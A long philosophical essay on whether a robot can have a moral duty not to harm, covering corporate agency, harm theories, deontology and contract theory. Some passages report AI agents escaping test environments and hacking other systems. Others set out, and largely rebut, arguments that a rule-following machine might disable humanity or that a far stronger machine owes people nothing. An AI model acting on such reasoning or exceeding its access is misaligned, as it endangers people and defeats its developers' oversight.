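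The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that, in Floridi and Sanders's terms, an artificial agent can be accountable without being responsible. A search-and-rescue dog can be the source of a morally good act, and we can correct or punish a dog that does damage, though we don't generally hold dogs morally responsible. Similarly, people can modify or delete an artificial agent that behaves badly.

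Critics can fairly say that this changes the subject. An email filter that runs by itself, reacts to new messages and revises its own rules would count as an agent. If the threshold covered deleting a patient's hospital appointment, a filter that did so would be evil, but it wouldn't have wronged the patient. The meaning of "accountable" has changed too. For Strawson, we hold someone to account by making a demand that they can understand. Modifying or deleting a program makes no demand on it, and belongs with what Strawson calls the objective attitude.

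Floridi and Sanders present their "mind-less morality" as a complement to the traditional approach, so they can accept much of this. Their threshold is a good way to measure compliance, and a regulator could use it without any theory of mind, but it doesn't establish whether the robot has a duty. The pedestrian and the programmer may both be describing the robot correctly for their own purposes, but the robot can't owe the bystander something at one level of description and nothing at another. And if the three features were enough for a duty, a heating system that learned its owners' habits would have a duty not to let them freeze, and neither reasoning nor feeling would matter.

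### What a company can believe

Corporations are a more useful comparison, because people already say that companies have duties, and few think a company feels guilty when it breaks one. Some philosophers regard talk of a company's duties as loose talk about the people who work there. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that it can be more than that, because a group can hold views that its members do not.

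Suppose the three directors of a delivery firm agree that it should recall its robots if and only if the robots injure more people than human couriers do, a faulty sensor is the cause, and the firm can afford to replace the sensor. The directors judge the evidence differently.

| | Too many injuries? | Sensor at fault? | Affordable? | Recall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
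| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result of the vote | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 3–0 |

If the directors vote on every question, the firm accepts that all three conditions for a recall are met but unanimously rejects the recall. It couldn't defend this combination to a regulator. One remedy is to vote only on the conditions and use those votes to determine whether to recall the robots. The firm then concludes that it should, although none of its directors thinks so. It could acquire a goal in the same way, by having the directors vote on the considerations for and against it.

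List and Pettit think that a group with stable procedures of this kind can be an agent in its own right. To be fit to be held responsible, the group must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and get evidence about its options, and control which one it takes. They don't require the group to have feelings. A robot that reflects on its route could in principle meet these conditions.

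Kendy Hess argues in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018) that firms can be moral agents bound by Kantian obligations without having phenomenal consciousness. She tests firms against three increasingly demanding standards.

1. *Acting on the right principles.* The agent acts on principles that everyone could follow, and treats humanity as an end. A firm could do this by refusing to sell robots that endanger pedestrians, whatever the profit.
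2. *Governing itself.* The agent gives itself these principles, treats its own "humanity" (its capacity to set and pursue ends) as an end, and acts out of respect for the moral law. A firm might adopt the rule through its own procedures and keep it because it is right, even after every director who voted for it has left.
3. *Using empathy.* To whatever extent morality requires it, the agent draws on information and insights that come from empathy. The firm might change a robot's design after its staff learn how frightening older pedestrians find it.

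Hess concludes that firms can meet all three standards. An obvious reply is that firms rely on their members' minds to do so. This reply is strongest for the third standard, since somebody on the staff has to find out how the pedestrians feel, and probably does so by sympathising with them. Even in the vote on the recall, a conscious person judged each of the conditions. We can therefore conclude from companies that an agent can have a duty without itself being conscious, but not that it could have one if nothing inside it were conscious, which is the case that matters for the robot.

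One could extend the example by replacing the firm's staff with software, one job at a time. Suppose a program takes over the injury statistics from Ana and makes the same judgements for the same reasons. It would be strange if the firm's duty to recall dangerous robots depended on whether Ana or the program did the job. If the replacements continued until nobody was left, a defender of the consciousness requirement would have to say that the duty disappeared at some point. They might accept that, and say that all that remained was machinery left behind by people who used to have duties. That position is awkward, but the example doesn't refute it.

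*Zombies Incorporated* takes the members' reply further, arguing that corporations lack a psychology like ours on the grounds that beings with one deserve an important kind of moral concern and corporations don't. It calls corporations "zombie agents", which imitate agency without having mental states. It still recommends praising and blaming them to a limited extent, partly as a bluff, because this may lead them to behave better.

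That may be good policy, but it doesn't show that a company has done anything wrong. Darwall, crediting Strawson, insists that the usefulness of blaming someone is the wrong kind of reason for thinking they deserve it. A teacher might improve a class's behaviour by blaming a pupil who had done nothing. So if companies have duties, it must be because of what they can understand and control. The argument about concern doesn't rule this out, since an agent with a psychology unlike ours could still respond to reasons.

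### Animals that act for moral reasons

Animals are nearly the reverse of companies, since many plainly have feelings but few, if any, seem to examine their reasons. In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), the philosopher Mark Rowlands argues that some animals are *moral subjects*, beings that act for moral reasons without being responsible for what they do. In a 1964 experiment, rhesus monkeys could get food by pulling either of two chains, but one chain also gave another monkey an electric shock. Most of the monkeys avoided that chain, and one went without food for days rather than pull either. If concern for the other monkey's distress moved them, Rowlands would say they acted for a moral reason, even though they couldn't have put it into words.

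A critic could say that the monkeys merely found the other animal's screams unpleasant. Rowlands can reply that people also find screams unpleasant and still care about whoever is screaming. The standard objection is that a monkey can't step back from its concern and ask whether to act on it. Rowlands doubts that this ability can explain everything that philosophers use it to explain. If people don't control their first impulses, it isn't obvious why they would control their second thoughts about them.

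Rowlands is right that reflection doesn't magically give an agent control, but it does make the agent responsive to more reasons. Someone who pities a screaming child can still hold her down for an injection, because he can ask whether his pity is a good guide here. A monkey that pulled the chain would have hurt another animal, but hardly anyone would say that it had a duty not to. So Rowlands's monkeys are evidence that an agent can act for moral reasons without being accountable, but they aren't examples of agents that have a duty without being accountable. A reflective robot might be able to evaluate its own motives, which the monkeys can't do, even if it lacked their sympathy.

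Taking part in enforcing rules is not enough to have moral duties either. Bryson (2016), in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, recalls breaking a capuchin monkey colony's rule that whoever possesses a thing owns it. The whole colony barked at her, including monkeys that hadn't seen the offence. The capuchins held her to account in a way, but this hardly shows that she had wronged them or that they have moral duties.

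### The case against machines that answer for themselves

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, mentions the monkeys while arguing that people should not build artificial moral agents. Her argument is about what to do rather than what machines are. She says we decide how to design our machines and, over time, what our ethical systems will recognise, so no discovery about intelligence can force us to accept artificial agents that answer for themselves. We also control when and how we create robots, which makes us responsible for them, and assigning that responsibility to the robot would mean disowning our own design. Bryson compares the robot to a dog or a car. An owner whose dog kills a child will not be charged with murder but may be guilty of negligence or manslaughter.

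She sees few benefits to offset this. Citizens might blame a robot instead of a politician for needless deaths in a war, and customers might spend money on a machine that their children or parents need. We could avoid harming the machines by not giving them ambitions or a fear of injury. She concludes that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to", though she admits this part of her case is debatable.

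Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, also object to companies explaining an AI agent's failure by saying that it acted autonomously. Engineers call a system autonomous when it runs without instructions at each step, whereas Kant used autonomy to mean giving oneself a moral law. If an agent deletes a company's working database, somebody still defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a meeting of AI scientists that machines are tools, not persons. He warned that granting them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave victims "to confront a faceless entity" (Catholic Culture, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*).

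The fear is reasonable, because people already use computers as an excuse. In the 1990s, Helen Nissenbaum listed blaming the computer as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the involvement of too many people, the acceptance of bugs as inevitable, and companies that own software but disclaim liability for it. Floridi and Sanders saw it as an advantage of their view that we would be less inclined to insist on finding a responsible human.

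But a popular excuse can still be a bad one. Like Tonkens's objection to Kantian machines, Bryson's argument implies that whoever builds the robot does wrong, but it doesn't imply that the robot may harm people.

### Why a machine's duty doesn't reduce its maker's

The worry that a machine's duty would excuse its makers assumes that any duty the machine takes on leaves less for them. But suppose a woman hires a man to burn down a rival's shop, causing £100,000 of damage. Each had a full duty not to bring about the fire, and neither can plead that the other had the same duty. Only the compensation is divided between them, because the owner can recover the £100,000 only once, so whatever the man pays reduces what the woman owes.

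In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Suppose one of these agents could weigh moral reasons, understood that it was breaking into someone else's computer, and did so because this helped it finish its task. Then it had a duty not to break in. Its developer had different duties, such as building a secure test environment, watching what the agent did, and helping the victims afterwards. The agent's wrongdoing would not release the developer from these duties. If the agent could only plan and had no duties, the developer's duties would be the same, just as Bryson's dog owner has to control a dog that has no idea what it is doing.

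Another person's free choice sometimes relieves us of responsibility, but not when we had a duty to prevent that choice. A shop that sells a kitchen knife is not usually to blame if the customer stabs someone with it, because the shop has no duty to supervise its customers. A prison guard who leaves a gate open can't excuse himself by saying that the escaped prisoner chose to rob a bank, because preventing that was the guard's job. A company that tests an agent in a closed environment is in the guard's position rather than the shop's, so it can't excuse itself by saying that the agent chose to hack a computer. If the company has reason to think the agent can choose to do wrong, it should take more care.

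Tollon expects situations in which no human is morally responsible but a machine may be. Such a situation could arise if the developers took every reasonable precaution and the agent did something nobody could have foreseen. But the developers would then be blameless because they had done what they should, whether or not the agent had duties. The same would be true if lightning had caused the damage.

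The Pope's warning is more persuasive about legal personhood, because the law can deliberately move liability from one party to another. Limited liability already means that shareholders usually lose no more than they invested when their company can't pay the people it has injured. A firm might likewise register each robot as a legal person with no assets and tell the bystander to sue the robot. This would be a good reason to reject such a law or to require insurance, but not to deny that the robot acted wrongly. An older argument against corporate moral agency, which *Zombies Incorporated* quotes from Hess, conflates moral agency with legal personhood. According to this argument, moral agents must be persons and persons have significant rights, so corporations, if they were moral agents, would have rights that it is absurd to give them. We can avoid the absurdity by denying that anything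 with duties must be a person with those rights.

Gaps in the law can also arise for reasons unrelated to machine agency. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think a research exemption puts the companies' tests outside the EU's AI Act. If they are right, a victim might have no remedy under the Act even if everyone agreed that AI agents were mere tools.

A maker's duties might shrink if its agent became more autonomous. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, asks whether an agent that changes its own programming could reach a point where its designer was no longer responsible for what it did. The case is partly like that of parents, who answer for much of what a small child does and little of what she does at forty, largely because they no longer have the right or the power to control her. A company that can still retrain its agent,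 restrict its access or switch it off has not reached that stage, however much of its program the agent has rewritten.

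## What the duty forbids and whom it protects

A robot that has a duty not to harm others must not make them worse off without adequate justification. To follow that duty, it would have to know what "worse off" is measured against, which justifications are adequate, and who counts among the "others". The arguments that try to derive the duty from reason differ on whom it covers, and some of them imply that it doesn't cover babies.

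### Worse off than what?

On the *counterfactual comparative account*, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off overall than they would have been without it. Nathan Hanna's *Harm* (2015) makes this precise by comparing what happens with the closest possible world in which the event doesn't occur. Such accounts are dominant, according to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), which announces a new argument against them by Adam Wingårdh.

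Suppose we could score how well the bystander's next year goes, from 0 to 100. If the robot takes the long route, the year scores 80. If it takes the short one, the bystander spends weeks in pain and loses wages, and the year scores 72. The short route therefore does 8 points of harm. On this account, the long route also harms the person waiting for the parcel, who gets it four minutes later, which might lower their score by 0.01 points. The robot can easily justify that harm, since the long route prevents a loss 800 times as large. The duty needs its clause about justification because almost anything we do leaves somebody slightly worse off than something else would have.

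Harm is measured against what would otherwise have happened, which may differ from how things were before. If the robot throws away a letter telling the bystander that they have won a prize, the robot has harmed them, even though they are no worse off than they were that morning.

The standard problem for the account is *preemption*. Suppose a second robot is right behind the first and would have broken the bystander's leg if the first had gone the other way. The bystander's year then scores 72 whatever the first robot does, so the account implies that the first robot does no harm, even though it broke the bystander's leg. This could happen often with machines. If a thousand robots run the same program, it might be true of each that the next one would have done the same.

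Some philosophers avoid this problem by dropping the comparison. Elizabeth Harman, for example, holds that causing someone to be in a bad state, such as pain, injury or early death, is enough for harm. The first robot caused the broken leg, so it harmed the bystander, no matter who was next in line. But the robot that threw away the letter caused no pain or injury, so this view has more trouble explaining what it did wrong. No definition seems to handle every case. The two-route case is easy because the short route counts as harmful on either view. A thousand robots with the same program shouldn't escape a duty that one robot would have.

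### Doing harm and allowing it

Suppose the robot takes the long route and passes a cyclist who has fallen. If it doesn't stop to call for help, she will be worse off than if it had, but most people would say that the robot *allowed* her to suffer harm rather than harmed her.

Some rules for machines forbid both harming people and allowing them to be harmed. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) adapts one such rule to AI systems, the First Law of Robotics from a 1942 story by Isaac Asimov. (The paper's concern is that engineers couldn't give a machine this law unless the machine shared our concept of harm.) A delivery robot that strictly followed the second part of the law would never deliver anything, because there is always someone it could be protecting from harm instead.

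James Rachels argued in 1975 that the difference between doing and allowing harm doesn't matter in itself. He imagined that Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his own cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Jones seems just as bad as Smith. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Warren Quinn replied that doing and allowing harm differ in how much justification they need. The police need less justification to enter your house than a stranger does, but if they have none, their break-in is no better than the stranger's. Similarly, killing can be harder to justify than letting someone die, even if the two are equally bad when unjustified.

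Quinn's reply applies well to the robot. If stopping would make a patient wait an extra hour for painkillers, the robot might be justified in passing a cyclist with a sprained wrist, but not in running into a cyclist and spraining her wrist to save that hour. Frances Kamm gives a case with higher stakes. A driver is taking five people to hospital for an anti-venom that they will die without, and somebody is blocking the road. It seems wrong to drive over that person, even to save the five.

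The line between doing harm and allowing it is hard to draw when an agent removes a barrier. Suppose the robot has stopped on a hill and is holding back a loose cart, which will roll into a child if the robot drives on. Jeff McMahan draws the line by considering who provided the protection, whether it needs anything more from them, and whether it is already working. The robot provided this protection and must stay to maintain it, so on his view it would merely allow the injury by leaving. If somebody else had wedged the cart with a brick and the robot knocked the brick away, the robot would be doing harm. This seems right, but a robot in no hurry should still stay where it is.

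Kamm has also asked whether the distinction between harming and failing to prevent harm applies to machines. One reason for prohibiting harm is the victim's moral status, which a machine can violate just as a person can. But people also have some freedom to pursue their own lives instead of constantly preventing harm, and a machine without experiences might not have that freedom. If the robot has no life of its own to pursue, it has less justification for passing the cyclist without helping. It might then have a stronger duty than we do to rescue people, but the same duty not to injure them.

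### Why the duty can't be "never harm"

Some harms are justified. A person may injure an attacker in self-defence, and a surgeon may perform a painful operation on a patient who agrees to it. *Deontological* theories, on which some acts are wrong for reasons other than their consequences, differ on whether it is permissible to harm an innocent person to prevent something much worse. Strict versions rule out killing one person even to save a million. Moderate versions permit killing one to save a million, but not to save only one or two.

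Even a robot that never meets an attacker or an emergency has to deal with risk. Suppose it can take the high street, take a path through the park, or stay where it is. The harm is measured in points on the bystander's scale.

| Option | Chance of an accident | Harm if it happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High street | 1 in 10,000 | 8 (a broken leg) | 0.0008 |
| Park path | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 (a bruise) | 0.0001 |
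| Staying put | 1 in 100,000 | 8 (someone trips over it) | 0.00008 |

D'Alessandro (2024) points out in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that almost every possible act has some chance of causing serious harm, so a robot would be unable to act at all if "never harm" meant never risking harm. Doing nothing would also break the rule.

An obvious repair is to ignore risks below some threshold, but this disregards how serious each harm would be. If the threshold were one in 5,000, the robot could take the high street, where it might break someone's leg, but not the park path, where the worst it could cause is a bruise. D'Alessandro adds that a threshold gives a machine no reason to choose the less harmful of two prohibited acts, such as causing a thousand deaths rather than human extinction. Thresholds also ignore how risks add up. If a thousand robots each made ten trips a day along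 the high street, they would break about one leg a day, even though the risk from each trip was below the threshold.

Comparing expected harm avoids these problems, but it can't be the whole duty either, because the robot would do least harm by never moving. The duty has to be something like a duty not to impose a risk on others unless the chance of the harm and its size are small enough, given what the act is for, which leaves a lot to judgement. Mitch Barrington, whom D'Alessandro quotes, lists five requirements for a satisfactory theory, including that good consequences should be able to justify small enough risks but not large ones. D'Alessandro thinks no theory has yet won wide acceptance. In the two-route case, the injury is certain and the benefit is trivial, so any plausible theory would prohibit the short route.

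### A machine that follows the rules and is still dangerous

D'Alessandro argues that a machine might be unsafe even if it followed deontological rules against harm. He thinks it could start from premises that many deontologists accept and reason its way to disaster, though he doesn't endorse that reasoning.

1. *Harms count for much more than benefits.* Moderate deontologists accept something like this to explain why we may not kill one person to save another.
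2. *Having a child causes both.* Every life includes pain. Suppose a life contains 90 units of good and 10 of bad, and harms count ten times as much as benefits. The bad then weighs 100 and the good 90, so it is wrong to create this person, although they will have a very good life.
3. *The machine expects to take part.* It predicts that people will use it to create vast numbers of new beings, for instance by helping them to settle other galaxies.
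4. *It must prevent its own future wrongs.* Deontologists usually say that each agent should make sure that it doesn't do wrong itself, and some think this includes wrongs it would do later. The machine may therefore decide to disable or exterminate humanity before anyone can use it in this way.

On the estimates D'Alessandro takes from Bostrom, the machine would be weighing about 10 billion existing people against at least 10²³ future ones. If it wanted to do as little wrong as possible over its whole existence, it would readily choose to wrong the smaller group.

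The second step is the easiest to resist, but the reply depends on what harm is. On the comparative account, being born doesn't make someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, because otherwise they wouldn't have existed. A person with 90 units of good and 10 of bad has therefore suffered no overall harm by being born. D'Alessandro's version of the argument needs a view closer to Harman's, on which causing pain is enough for harm. The comparative reply makes it harder to explain why it would be wrong to create a child whose life was nothing but agony. We could answer that such a life is worse than never existing, or that some other duty forbids creating it.

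The result also depends on the size of the asymmetry. If harms counted only twice as much as benefits, the bad in this life would weigh 20 and creating the person would be fine. D'Alessandro considers this repair but worries that the theory looks less like deontology the closer harms and benefits come to counting equally. The online essay *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* observes that most deontologists accept some asymmetry and still think people may have children. They presumably don't believe that harms count ten times as much as benefits.

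The fourth step is doubtful for a different reason. Suppose I have poisoned a pot of tea and changed my mind, but I can warn the person about to drink it in time only by driving over somebody lying unconscious in the road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this case. Driving over that person seems wrong, even if five people are about to drink the tea and I will otherwise have killed them all. If I may not kill one person to avoid having killed five, a machine may not kill people to avoid doing wrong later. Several philosophers disagree, though, and D'Alessandro has a version of the argument that avoids the problem. In it, a machine that refused to harm anyone might still try to persuade us to stop having children, and might succeed if it were superhumanly persuasive.

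A related argument counts against ordinary deliveries. In *The Paralysis Argument* (2021), Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, we should do as little as possible. Driving to the shop for milk delays other drivers. Some of them will conceive a child later that day, and the delay changes which child they conceive. Some of those children, or their descendants, will cause deaths that would not otherwise have occurred. The trip will also lead to unforeseen benefits, but Mogensen and MacAskill don't think that doing good has the same special importance as doing harm (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, 2025). They regard their conclusion as absurd and present it as a problem for the theories that imply it.

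Charlotte Unruh replies in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* that when an act doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm beforehand, doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it. D'Alessandro thinks this reply is correct. If the robot takes the long route, it will change who gets born, but nobody alive or yet to be born can complain that its choice made their prospects look worse. If it takes the short route, it raises the bystander's chance of a broken leg from almost nothing to certainty.

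These replies answer the most alarming versions of the argument, but they don't refute D'Alessandro's broader claim that a machine could sincerely try to fulfil its duty not to harm, misunderstand what that duty requires, and do terrible harm as a result. People make similar mistakes, but D'Alessandro points out that common sense and social pressure usually hold them back, and we can't rely on either to restrain a machine.

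Training a machine to defer to people instead also carries risks. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models on different statements of character, including one for a virtuous agent and one for a subordinate agent. Making a model systematically subordinate to human authorities reduced behaviour that would threaten humanity if the model were very powerful, but it also made it easier for users to get the model to do other unsafe things. A robot that always obeyed its owner would not act on its own conclusions about the morality of procreation, but the bystander's safety would depend on the owner's good will.

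### Babies and dogs

If the duty not to harm depends only on the harm to the victim, the robot must spare a baby or a dog on the short route. But Kant's argument covers only rational beings and Gewirth's covers only agents, and babies and most animals are neither.

Kant accepted this about animals. He thought we have duties *regarding* them but none *to* them. In a passage Kahn quotes, Kant says that mistreating animals "weakens and gradually uproots" a natural disposition that helps us behave morally towards one another. A man who kicks his dog may come to care less when people are in pain. This explanation seems wrong even for people, since kicking the dog would be wrong even if the man died that evening without meeting anyone else. It works even less well for a robot, because a robot with no natural sympathy has none to lose. On Kant's account, such a robot seems to have no reason at all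 not to kick the dog.

Kant's followers have more to say about babies. Allen Wood suggests that we should respect the fragments and preconditions of rational nature as well as complete persons. In *The problem of the Kantian line*, Kahn objects that oxygen is also a precondition of rational nature as we know it, and nobody thinks we owe respect to oxygen. He offers four other reasons to treat children as persons:

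- they become persons only if other people treat them as persons;
- we can't tell exactly when a child becomes one, so it is better to be careful, as we would be with a basket of beads if we knew that one of them was a real pearl;
- a child who will soon be a person is already valuable, as an oyster is when its pearl is nearly ready;
- treating children badly dulls our sympathies.

The last reason fails for the robot, as it did with the dog, but the others could apply. A robot that broke a baby's leg would be damaging something that will become a person. Those other reasons give the dog little protection, since it won't become a person and there is little doubt about whether it already is one.

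Korsgaard tries to extend Kant's protection to animals directly. Her earlier argument was that we must value our own rational nature and therefore everyone else's. She now adds that we are animals too, and that much of what we value in our own lives, such as freedom from pain, is good for us as animals. If I treat my own pain as important, to be consistent I must treat a hen's pain as important too. In a stronger version of the argument, I value the *self* for whom things can go well or badly. That self is an animal, so I must treat all animals as ends in themselves.

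Kahn replies that people may value their animal nature only as the animal nature of a rational being. Korsgaard thinks nobody could sincerely say this. She asks us to imagine that we are about to lose our reason and can decide now whether somebody will torture us afterwards, and she thinks we would surely care. Kahn isn't so sure. When he asks his students whether they should fear torture that will happen after someone has wiped their memories, only a handful say yes. And people who do care may be like people who care what happens to their own corpses, which doesn't show that they value corpses in general.

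The classroom evidence is weak, because people can easily stay calm about torture they are only imagining. Kahn's objection that the extension conflicts with Korsgaard's original argument is better. If the power of rational choice is what makes anything else good, my comfort seems to matter because I am a rational being, and that reason does not apply to the hen's comfort.

Even if Korsgaard can answer Kahn, her argument doesn't show that the robot has a duty to spare the dog on the short route. She argues that an agent that values its own animal nature must, to be consistent, value that of other animals. The robot has no animal nature. If it has never felt pain, it has never treated its own pain as important, so it can ignore the dog's pain without contradicting itself.

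### Gewirth on doubtful and partial agents

In *Gewirth versus Kant on Kant's Maxim of Reason*, Beyleveld explains that Gewirth's principle protects agents but lets them give up this protection as long as they don't do disproportionate damage to anyone else, while Kant's humanity formula forbids people to injure themselves except to prevent something at least as bad. Suppose a stunt performer agrees to let the robot knock her down for a film, knowing that it will probably break her leg. The robot may do so on Gewirth's view but probably not on Kant's.

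A baby can't agree to anything, and may not act for purposes either. In doubtful cases, Beyleveld advised treating apparent agents as agents, because mistaking a non-agent for an agent is safer than the reverse. He doesn't let an agent escape the duty by suggesting that other people might not exist. A robot that wondered whether the street was a simulation built to test it would still have to take the long route, unless it had much better evidence than its own doubt.

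Under Gewirth's principle of proportionality, beings that have some of the abilities of an agent, but not enough to be full agents, have rights in proportion to those abilities. A child of six can form plans but not run her own life, so she has a full right not to have her leg broken but not a right to live alone. A dog has less ability and so fewer rights. Gewirth treats full agency as a threshold above which everyone has the same rights, so a machine much cleverer than we are would not have more rights than a human being.

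The principle gives sensible answers, but it is hard to see how it follows from his argument. An agent had to grant rights to others because they were agents too, so the robot doesn't contradict itself by denying a dog any rights if the dog isn't an agent. Beyleveld and Shaun Pattinson therefore prefer to make our care proportional to the evidence that a creature is an agent, so that the more it behaves like one, the more care we should take. This gives the dog some protection, since it does seem to want things and try to get them, but it gives less to a newborn baby, which behaves much less like an agent.

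In *Artificial Moral Patients*, Nye and Yoldas take the simpler view that we have a duty not to harm any being that can be harmed in the morally important sense, and that a being needs only a mind to be harmed in this way. A car can be damaged but not harmed in this sense, because nothing matters to it. They consider it arbitrary to accept that a creature can suffer as we do but deny it protection because it lacks some intellectual ability. Their view protects the baby and the dog without making exceptions for them. It also fits the weak reading and, like that reading, assumes that harm matters.

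### When the machine is much stronger than we are

Some philosophers derive moral duties from an agreement. On these theories, whether a robot has a duty to a bystander may depend on what each could do to the other.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined creatures living among us that are rational but so much weaker than we are that they could never make us feel the effects of their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could have no rights or property. His reason was that justice exists because it is useful to those who practise it, and we would gain nothing from practising it with them. He thought this was our position with animals. He also said that Europeans had been tempted to see themselves in this position towards the native peoples of America, and had thrown off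 the restraints of both justice and humanity.

Compared with a very powerful machine, we would be the weak creatures, and the machine would owe us kindness at most. Hume thought kindness came from sympathy, so a machine with no sympathy might not owe us even that.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier developed the idea of mutual advantage, arguing that moral rules are constraints that self-interested people would rationally accept because everyone does better if everyone accepts them. Suppose that people and a machine each start with 10 points. Either side loses 2 points if it restrains itself, for instance by taking longer routes. If people don't restrain themselves, an equally strong machine loses 5 points, but a much stronger one is unharmed. If the machine doesn't restrain itself, people lose 5 points, whether it is equally strong or much stronger.

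| Who shows restraint | People | Equal machine | Much stronger machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Only the machine | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Only people | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Neither | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The equal machine has a reason to agree, because it gets 8 if both sides show restraint and 5 if neither does. It would do better still by breaking the agreement while people kept it, but Gauthier argues that people will cooperate only with those they can see are disposed to keep agreements, so the machine benefits from having that disposition. The stronger machine gets 10 without an agreement and 8 with one, so it has no reason to agree and, on this theory, no duty.

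People could try to pay the stronger machine for its restraint. If they gave it 3 points and didn't restrain themselves, it would have 11 points instead of 10 and they would have 7 instead of 5. Everyone would gain, but this is a protection racket, in which pedestrians pay a robot not to break their legs. Gauthier tries to exclude such deals with a proviso that nobody may improve their own position by making others worse off, which would also exclude the short route. But he thinks people have reason to accept the proviso only if they expect to gain from cooperating, so a machine that expects to gain nothing has no reason to accept it. In any case, a machine that much stronger than we are could take the 3 points without agreeing to anything.

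Real machines may depend on us for electricity and repairs, in which case agreement could benefit both sides. But the bystander would then be protected only as long as the machine depended on us. Gauthier accepts a similar result for animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities, who he says fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Most people would take this as a reason to think the theory leaves out a large part of morality.

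T. M. Scanlon's contract theory doesn't depend on bargaining power. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, he says that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. The bystander can reasonably reject a principle that lets robots break people's legs to save a few minutes, because broken legs are a far greater burden than a short delay. The robot's strength makes no difference, since being able to ignore an objection doesn't answer it. Scanlon also suggests that a trustee could raise objections for those who can't speak for themselves, which would cover the baby and might cover the dog.

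D'Alessandro worries about the word "reasonably" in Scanlon's test, because a machine that was certain of its moral theory might conclude that anyone who disagreed was being irrational, and discount their objections. The machine's certainty would make it more dangerous but would not make its conduct right, because the test depends on which objections are actually reasonable, and a machine can be wrong about that.

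The theory also assumes that agents care about being able to justify themselves to others. Scanlon thinks that most of us do, and that this explains why wrongdoing bothers us, but a robot might not care at all. He holds that reasons don't depend on what an agent wants, so he can say that the robot still has a reason to act in ways it could justify to the bystander and does wrong when it ignores that reason. Gauthier can't say this about the stronger machine.
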